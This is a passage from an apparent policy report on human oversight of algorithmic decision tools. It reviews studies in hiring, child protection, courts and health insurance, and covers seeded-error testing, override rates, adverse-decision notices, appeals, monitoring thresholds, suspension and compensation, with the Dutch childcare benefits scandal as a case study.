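The average gap may have shrunk because the number of decisions rose, from 8 alone to 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so random variation always raises the average, especially when there are few decisions. People who tossed a coin for every candidate would have had average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the results are so close to the coin-toss figures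 that this measure can't show that the charts reduced bias. An employer that compares its recruiters' gaps before and after a change should use the same number of files each time.

In the second study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed real recruitment for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI tool suggested 100 candidates, and recruiters could look at the list or skip it and search the CV database themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared the selection rates of women and men.

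| How Jobindex found the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.854 |

The combination gave the fairest lists, but recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of jobs differed from the start. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters looked at the list, which implies about 0.68 for jobs where they skipped it. Much of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 could therefore come from the jobs.

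A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the AI's top suggestions to 0.791 for the people they contacted from it. This is good evidence that recruiters' choices made the AI's lists more balanced, even though the pages they searched hid names, photos and gender. The comparison doesn't show that the choices were better in other ways, because Jobindex didn't know which candidates got the jobs.

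### Child protection

Child protection provides some of the best field evidence, because staff make real decisions and researchers can check what later happened to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a US county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They could ignore the score, and consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

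Giving teams the score reduced later hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% without increasing the number of investigations. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

The trial shows that the tool helped the staff. It is less certain that the staff improved on the tool, because legal and practical constraints meant the trial could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The gaps in harm between racial and income groups also halved, but that result was not statistically significant.

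A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more direct test of human review. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline workers who began seeing risk scores in August 2016. Some scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of the true values. When a score was high enough, the screen labelled an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the case.

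Workers investigated 66% of all the cases with that label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, which is a fairly small difference. They were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been sound.

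Green cites this study as an exception in his case against oversight mandates. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call, look up the original records and draw on their experience of deciding without a score.

### Courts

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which researchers gave a judge risk scores and recommendations in randomly selected bail cases. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the judge followed about 70% of the recommendations, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a language model of the time, would have made the decisions less accurate. Only one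 judge took part, so the results could differ in another court.

Default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, show more clearly how hard it is to meet the net-benefit condition. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt buyers' requests against seven legal requirements. A randomly chosen group used an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 26%. These students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students avoided.

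In 204 reviews under each condition, 11 involved a request that the court should have rejected outright.

| | Bad requests caught, of 11 | Valid requests wrongly rejected, of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 8 | About 35 |
| Students with the assistant | 9 | About 17 |
| Approving everything | 0 | 0 |

Approving every request would have caused 11 mistakes, fewer than either group of students made. But a wrongful judgment can take part of someone's wages, while a wrongful rejection may only delay a company. With the assistant, the review does more good than harm if a wrongful judgment is about twice as bad as a wrongful rejection, but without the assistant it would have to be more than four times as bad.

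The real court approved almost everything. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. In a sample of 92 requests, 6 had defects that should have prevented a judgment, and the court rejected none of those 6.

### What the pooled evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the main summary of earlier experiments, but it is now mostly of historical interest. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them on AI that did not generate text or images. On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, where g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores). Combinations did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

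Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks. The −0.35 estimate also rests on just 171 results, because few experiments measured AI alone. Still, the two analyses found effects in the same direction, using almost entirely separate sets of studies.

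The earlier example assumed that recruiters working alone would make about 1,000 mistakes a month. The average experiment suggests that with the tool they would make fewer, but not fewer than the 500 the tool would make alone. The example's two-stage review was supposed to cut the total to about 300. That is possible, because results vary widely around the average, but the employer should not count on it before testing its recruiters.

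### Why the results differ

Reviewers seem to do best when they have information that the tool lacks.

| Study | What people had that the tool lacked | People with the tool, compared with the tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and lending experiment | Nothing | Earned less |
| Child protection trial | Details of the current allegation | Probably better, by estimate |
| Bail trial | The wider case file | Better |
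| Default judgments | A way to check quotations against the originals | Slightly better on six of seven requirements, possibly by chance |

Extra information helps only if people know which parts matter. *Man and machine* describes research on 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The successful judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

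The task also makes a difference. A law student can confirm the date of a last payment by opening the right page, but a recruiter has no such way to check how someone will do the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading instruments, and algorithm aversion in predictions about people. Gaudeul and colleagues' result fits that pattern.

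Checking an AI system's answers does not guarantee that errors are caught. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people who researched such answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. In a 2023 study described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Reviewers also have little reason to keep checking a tool that is usually right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters who had a better AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than those who had a deliberately imperfect one.

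People may also behave differently when the stakes are real. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment lost a small amount of money for a bad choice, whereas a hotline worker's mistake may leave a child in danger. *Man and machine* finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and cites evidence from Virginia that the scores' influence declined over time. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of the controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) attributes much of the conflict between studies to vague task descriptions and too little testing with the tools' intended users. An employer therefore can't look up how often its own recruiters would catch an AI system's mistakes.

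### Seeded error tests

An organisation can measure its catch rate by mixing outputs it knows are wrong into real cases. The example employer could take 100 old files in which the tool rejected someone the panel found qualified, change the names and dates, and add them to a month's 6,480 real rejections. Reviewing the extra files would take 10 hours at six minutes each. The software must stop letters from going out for these files, and the recruiters shouldn't know which files are tests.

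If the recruiters catch 40 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between about 31% and 50%. With 50 files, 20 catches would give a range of 28% to 54%. Estimating a catch rate for each group takes 100 seeded files from each, or results from several months.

The result depends on which errors the analyst seeds, because recruiters will notice a transcript full of nonsense more easily than a score that undervalues a foreign degree. The analyst should include each kind of error in about the proportion in which the tool makes it, and report the results for each kind separately. Seeding too many files would make recruiters unusually alert, but adding 100 raises the share of wrong rejections only from 5% to 6.4%, which they are unlikely to notice.

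A catch rate is of little use without the wrongful reversal rate. The employer should therefore also seed files that the tool rejected correctly, and it needs many more of these. If recruiters wrongly reverse 2 out of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. With a catch rate of 40%, review breaks even at a wrongful reversal rate of 2.1%, so review could be doing either a lot of good or serious harm. Even 20 reversals out of 1,000 leave a range of 1.3% to 3.1%, which still includes the break-even rate. It would be cheaper to have the panel judge a sample of the real rejections that recruiters overturned.

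*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software development, recommends repeating seeded tests over time and testing reviewers without the machine's help. If recruiters recognise a qualified applicant when they see only the application, but not when they also see a low score, the score is misleading them. If they miss the applicant both times, they need training or better information.

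### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second person judges a sample of real files without seeing the tool's output or the first reviewer's decision. It can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant as a test. The analyst already reads 500 sampled files a month and could read them blind at no extra cost.

The sample must include recommendations that reviewers accepted as well as those they overturned. Suppose the recruiters catch 40% of the 324 wrongful rejections and wrongly reverse 2% of the correct rejections. They would leave about 194 qualified people among about 6,200 upheld rejections. A sample of 200 would include about six of them, and the analyst could conclude only that the recruiters had missed between 90 and 400 people. Blind re-review is therefore better at finding new kinds of error than at measuring the catch rate, and it works best alongside seeded tests.

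The second reader can also be wrong. When they and the recruiter disagree, a third person should judge the file without knowing who said what. If the second readers are often wrong, the files are hard to judge, and the employer should be slower to blame the recruiters.

### Override rates

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, can't show on its own whether review is working. Three very different teams could each override 390 of the tool's 10,000 recommendations:

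| Team | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturns only wrong recommendations | 390 | 0 | 390 fewer |
| Catches 40% and wrongly reverses 2% | 200 | 190 | 10 fewer |
| Overturns recommendations at random | About 20 | About 370 | About 350 more |

An override rate of zero is still a warning sign. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with close reading of individual cases, since frequent corrections are not necessarily good ones. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds a check on whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. The analyst could read 20 overturned and 20 upheld recommendations each month and trace each decision to the letter the applicant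 received.

Override rates by group can reveal reviewers' own bias. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research from Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool was part of a bail reform, but racial disparities in release grew. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score, but they also protected young people by departing from recommendations that would have lengthened their sentences.

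Equal override rates can be unfair too. Suppose the example employer's recruiters overturn 5% of rejections in each group, which is 180 in group A and 144 in group B. Group A had only 120 wrongful rejections, so at least 60 of its reversals must be mistakes. Group B had 204, so the recruiters left at least 60 qualified people rejected. Perfect reviewers would have overturned 3.3% in group A and 7.1% in group B. The employer should compare each group's override rate with the tool's error rate for that group, and run seeded tests in both.

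*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the Commission's experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The employer can do this by showing recruiters the seeded files they missed and discussing them. It should not rank recruiters by the results, because the samples are too small. If each of four recruiters gets 25 seeded errors and one catches 10, that recruiter's true catch rate could be anywhere from 23% to 59%.

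## Notice, appeal, monitoring and suspension

Recruiters who catch 40% of the tool's wrongful rejections still send rejection letters to about 194 qualified people a month. These applicants can challenge the result only if the letter gives enough information to show what went wrong. The employer also has to look for faults that no single applicant could see.

### What the notice must contain

Colorado's Act requires two notices. A deployer must tell people before it uses a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must write to that person within 30 days. This second notice must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also explain how to correct wrong data, ask for human review, and find out the tool's name, version, developer and data sources.

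The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* also required notices to give the principal reasons for a decision. A deployer could not just cite its internal standards or policies, but "credit score and length of employment" would have been specific enough. If a score contributed to the outcome, the notice had to give the score and the data behind it. If the tool had inferred something about the person, such as their social class from their address and work history, the notice had to identify the inference. The draft in effect barred tools that nobody could explain, because a deployer unable to explain how its tool influenced a decision would have broken the rule.

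Lawyers disagree about whether the October draft requires employers to give principal reasons. Mondaq reports that the state removed the separate duty to give them but left the phrase in several examples. National Law Review still lists them among the required contents. An employer that gives principal reasons is safe on either reading.

US credit law is stricter than the August draft in one respect. Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and under the federal regulation it is not enough to cite "internal standards" or failure to reach a qualifying score. This rule is sensible because an applicant who learns only that a score was too low has nothing to check. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. A lender's federal notice can also serve as its Colorado notice if it includes the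 extra information the state requires.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The contract cost €10 a month, and her dispute with the credit agency over how it had explained its assessment went through the Austrian authorities and courts for years. The Court said that neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, but that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

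That right covers only decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The July 2026 amendment postponed a different chapter of the Act, but Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so applicants probably can't use it before December 2027.

| Rule | Who is entitled to an explanation | What they get | When |
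|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Anyone a lender turns down | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | Usually within 30 days of a complete application |
| Colorado's Act | Anyone with an adverse outcome that a tool materially influenced | The decision, the tool's role and their rights | Within 30 days of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone subject to an automated decision who asks | How the system used their data to reach the result | Normally within a month of asking |
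| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No fixed deadline |

California's rules require more of the explanation to come before the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the advance notice must describe what kinds of data affect the output, what part a human plays, and how a person can opt out. A business can offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out. It need not offer either for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, as long as the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

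### A notice the example employer could send

A good reason is one that the applicant can recognise as wrong. The sentence that a recruiter writes about each rejected file usually meets that test, and it can go straight into the letter:

> On 8 March we decided not to invite you to an interview for the warehouse supervisor job. A screening tool turned your recorded answers into text and gave you a fit score of 52 out of 100. It recommends an interview at 60 or above. A recruiter then read your application, listened to your recording and made the decision. The main reason was that the job requires a year's experience with refrigerated goods, and we found none in your application or recording. With that experience, your score would have been about 63. You can read the transcript and your application, and correct any mistakes, at [link]. The same page gives the tool's name, version and developer,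 and the sources of your data. A different recruiter will review your application if you ask at [link] or on [number], and you can add documents. If you ask by 15 March, we will answer before we fill the job. You can still ask after that date.

The sentence about a score of 63 is useful only if someone has tested it by changing the input and running the tool again. The letter must also give the recruiter's real reason. If the tool lowered the applicant's score because of a career break but the recruiter rejected them over refrigerated goods, the letter should mention both. Otherwise the applicant can't challenge the effect of the career break on the score.

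The offer to answer before filling the job matters more than any legal deadline. According to Staney, Colorado's adopted rules give a deployer 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to finish the review. An employer that used all of its time could send the notice on day 30 and the answer on day 75, when somebody else would already have started work.

Correcting data doesn't automatically correct the decision. Colorado's Act lets people fix factual errors, but it does not oblige anyone to change an opinion, a prediction or a score. An applicant could correct a garbled transcript and still be left with the score based on it. According to National Law Review, the October draft would have required deployers to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. The example employer should also rescore the application and have a recruiter read it again,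 without waiting for the applicant to ask a second time.

### Records that can reconstruct a decision

An appeal reviewer, a court or an auditor needs to see what the tool and the recruiter had in front of them on the day. For each applicant, the employer should keep:

- the application and recording as the applicant sent them, and the transcript as the tool scored it
- the version of the tool, its settings and the threshold in force
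- the score, the recommendation, and any explanation or warning the tool displayed
- the recruiter's name, what they opened and when, their first judgement and any later change
- the reason for the decision, the notice, and the date it went out
- any correction, appeal and result, including the cause of a reversal

Keeping a copy of the data behind a decision is safer than linking to it. If the record only links to a database that someone has since corrected, an investigator will see the corrected data, not the data that produced the low score.

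The analyst can test the archive each quarter by trying to reproduce the scores of ten old decisions. This will fail if the developer has retired the model, which is common with language models that run on the developer's own computers. In that case the employer needs the full input and output from the day of the decision, along with any instructions it gave the model.

Keeping every record for Colorado's three-year minimum could mean storing more than 230,000 video recordings of applicants the employer rejected, which is a privacy risk. The Act covers only records reasonably necessary to show compliance, so the employer could delete most recordings earlier and keep the transcripts, scores and reasons. It shouldn't delete any recording while the applicant can still appeal or while a fault is under investigation.

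### How an appeal should work

An appeal needs to be free, open to new evidence and quick enough to change the result. The applicant should not have to prove that the tool malfunctioned, since the employer holds that evidence. A new reviewer then looks at the whole case. Under the August draft, the more serious the outcome, the more that reviewer would need to know about the subject, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. An appeal over medical care would therefore need someone with more expertise than an appeal over an interview.

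Every successful appeal should prompt a search for similar cases. If an applicant wins because the tool ignored a foreign licence, the employer should look for every other applicant with that kind of licence, since they have the same grounds for appeal and may not know it.

Managers often misread the share of appeals that succeed, which depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose 30% of the 324 qualified people the tool rejected appeal, but only 1% of the 6,156 unqualified people it rejected do. That makes about 97 appeals from qualified people and 62 from unqualified people. Reviewers who judged every case correctly would reverse 61% of the appealed rejections, although only 5% of all rejections were wrong. If everyone were equally likely to appeal, the same reviewers would reverse 5%.

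A low rate of successful appeals is as hard to interpret as a high one. It could mean that the original decisions were good, that people with strong cases gave up, or that reviewers deferred to their colleagues.

### Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has the same problem. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. They often require approval before treatment. In 2024, according to the health policy organisation KFF, they handled nearly 53 million requests for approval and refused 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.5% of the refusals, and about 81% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

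Successful appeals amounted to about 9% of all refusals. The share that an appeal would have changed could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the patients who did not appeal would have won, to 98%, if all of them would have. The figures therefore do not establish that four refusals in five are wrong.

A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of how many are wrong. The US health department's inspector general had experts examine 250 refusals of approval that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure and the 81% success rate for appeals come from different years and measure slightly different things, since some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. But the gap between them is far too wide to use one as a substitute for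 the other.

Even if insurers should have approved only 13% of the 4.1 million requests they refused in 2024, that would be more than 500,000 wrongful refusals, compared with about 380,000 successful appeals. Some of those appeals overturned refusals that were correct on the evidence the insurer had, so the number of wrongful refusals that nobody reversed could be well above the difference between the two figures.

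Patients are suing over the role of algorithms in these refusals. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs claim that the insurer used those estimates to cut off care, overriding doctors. They also allege a 90% error rate, based on the share of refusals reversed on appeal. Inferring the error rate this way is the mistake described above, and the case would be stronger without it. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

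In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The plan documents had promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. The ruling assumed the allegations were true and did not test them. Even so, the surviving claims matter to deployers, because a statement that "a clinician decides" or "a recruiter decides" can become an enforceable promise.

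Medicare's automatic second review of refused care deserves copying. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask, so patients too ill to appeal again still get a second review. When a delay could seriously harm a patient's health, the plan must decide the first appeal within 72 hours.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

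Tens of thousands of parents in the Netherlands went through a system with notices, appeals and courts, and lost for years. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, then checked whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they received no information about why a score was high.

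Besides flagging parents through the model, the authority investigated whole childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects. The main cause of families' ruin was the recovery rule, under which parents who could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs in full had to repay the entire allowance. Suppose a parent received €10,000, owed a contribution of €1,000 and could document only €800 of it. The authority would demand all €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reduced the allowance slightly. The authority also refused affordable payment plans to parents it labelled grossly negligent.

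An appeal can't correct a bad rule if the people hearing it believe they must apply the rule. Parents appealed, and some went to court, but the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Australia's tribunal had rejected the method behind Robodebt but lacked the power to end the scheme, whereas the Dutch court had that power and for years did not use it.

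In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. In August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and also called for compensation. The government changed course only after further pressure from journalists, lawyers and two members of parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

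Many parents went deep into debt, and some lost homes or jobs. Authorities placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, according to Statistics Netherlands, though its later research found no sign that this happened more often than in similar families.

The government offered victims a flat payment of €30,000 and compensation for larger losses. By 2025 roughly 70,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on their actual losses, more than five years after the court changed its position. Assessing each claim individually has made redress slow, even for recognised victims.

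Two simple statistics would have exposed much of this early: the share of checked families without Dutch nationality, and the size of each repayment demand compared with the error behind it. Someone with the power to stop the demands would also have had to look at these figures.

### Setting limits before launch

As with the test for bias, the decision owner should fix the limits for monitoring in advance, because a bad month always comes with an explanation. Suppose the example employer has installed the better transcription module, which cut the number of qualified people missed in group B from 204 to 114 a month. The main danger is that an update brings the old fault back. The analyst could track these figures:

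| Each month | Expected | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for all applicants | 0.76 | Below 0.72 | Below 0.72 two months running |
| Qualified people among 250 sampled rejections in group B | 10 | 16 or more | 22 or more, or 16 or more two months running |
| Seeded errors that recruiters catch, out of 100 | 40 | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 20 |
| Successful appeals with the same cause | 0 or 1 | 3 | 10 |
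| Letters sent before the review ended | 0 | – | 1 |

The limits for investigation are based on normal monthly variation. If the tool did not change, the impact ratio would fall below 0.72 by chance in about one month in 30, and the sample would contain 16 or more qualified people in about one month in 20. If the old fault returned, the ratio would cross its limit about 83% of the time and the sample about 70%. The ratio is more sensitive because it uses all 10,000 applicants, but the sample is still necessary because a change in the mix of applicants can also lower the ratio.

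Together, the first three measures would raise a false alarm about once every ten months, which is tolerable if an investigation takes an analyst a day or two. The limits for suspension are further from the expected values because suspending the tool is more disruptive than investigating it, and they should reflect how much harm the decision owner will accept. Finding 22 qualified people in the sample would suggest that the tool was missing about 250 a month in group B, more than twice the expected number.

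The analyst should compare each month's figures with those at launch, not only with the previous month's. A tool that gets slightly worse every month may never cross a limit set relative to the month before. Group A needs the same sample, even though the known fault affects group B.

Monitoring should also cover rates of adverse outcomes. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. An increase that large should have led a company with any limit in place to stop and investigate, although the figures alone don't show what caused it or how many refusals were wrong.

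Some events should lead to suspension without statistical evidence. Examples are an untested update, a score the employer can't reproduce or explain, and a fault the developer has confirmed but not fixed.

### Stopping the tool

When an employer suspends the tool, it should first hold any unsent rejections. It then needs another way to decide on applications. Returning to the previous version is quickest if that version was sound. Otherwise, recruiters have to read all 10,000 applications, which takes about 260 hours a month more than reviewing the tool's recommendations in two stages. The employer should arrange those hours before launch, because it will leave the tool on if recruiters don't have time to take over.

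Switching everything off can also do harm. Under the earlier assumptions, recruiters working alone would miss about 370 qualified people a month, more than the 324 the tool rejected with its original fault. If the fault affects only recordings with bad audio, it is better to send those to recruiters and let the tool score the rest. A fault of unknown extent justifies switching the tool off entirely. In a benefits system, the safe default is usually to keep paying people until the agency has fixed the problem.

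The person who suspends the tool should tell the recruiters, the chief operating officer and the developer the same day. Applicants whose decisions are on hold need to know about the delay. Under the AI Act, a deployer that suspects a high-risk system poses a serious risk must also inform the developer and the market surveillance authority, the regulator for such systems.

Since April 2026, Memorandum M-25-21 has required US federal agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use of AI that does not meet the minimum practices, which include testing, monitoring, human oversight and a route to appeal. Agencies also had to explain in their compliance plans how they would terminate noncompliant systems.

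An agency can waive a required practice and keep using the system, which weakens the duty to stop noncompliant uses. The memo requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers but not to announce which systems they have stopped using. A system may disappear from an agency's inventory because it broke the rules, its contract ended or it became part of a larger system. Outsiders can still check for one kind of breach by looking for active high-impact uses that lack both a required practice and a published waiver. Agencies could make the duty much easier to enforce by publishing the date and reason whenever they stop a high-impact use.

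### Finding and compensating people

Fixing the tool helps only future applicants. Suppose an update broke the transcription module and nobody noticed for three months. The tool would have turned down an additional 270 qualified people in group B. If recruiters caught 40% of those mistakes, 162 people would still have lost an interview.

The employer can find most of them, but only if it has kept the recordings. It should run all the recordings from those months through the repaired module, whatever group the applicants belong to, and pick out everyone whose new score passes the threshold. That would be about 285 people. Recruiters had already invited 108 of them, so fewer than 180 files need another reading, which would take about 18 hours.

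Waiting for people to come forward would work much less well, because the applicants don't know that the module failed. The Dutch government relied on applications, and its officials had to assess tens of thousands of people they did not recognise as victims while recognised victims waited. Australia could identify most of the debts affected by Robodebt from its own files and repay them.

Repaying a debt at least restores the money, but an employer cannot restore an interview for a job that someone else now holds. It can offer an interview for the next similar vacancy and pay for the lost chance. English courts have accepted claims for a lost chance since 1911, when Eva Chaplin won £100 because a theatre manager told her too late about an interview. She was one of 50 finalists for 12 acting jobs, so nobody could show that she would have got one. If one in eight qualified interviewees gets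 the job, and the job would have paid $8,000 more than the person earned instead, the average loss is $1,000. For 162 people the total is $162,000, which the chief operating officer can compare with the cost of checking each update before it goes live.
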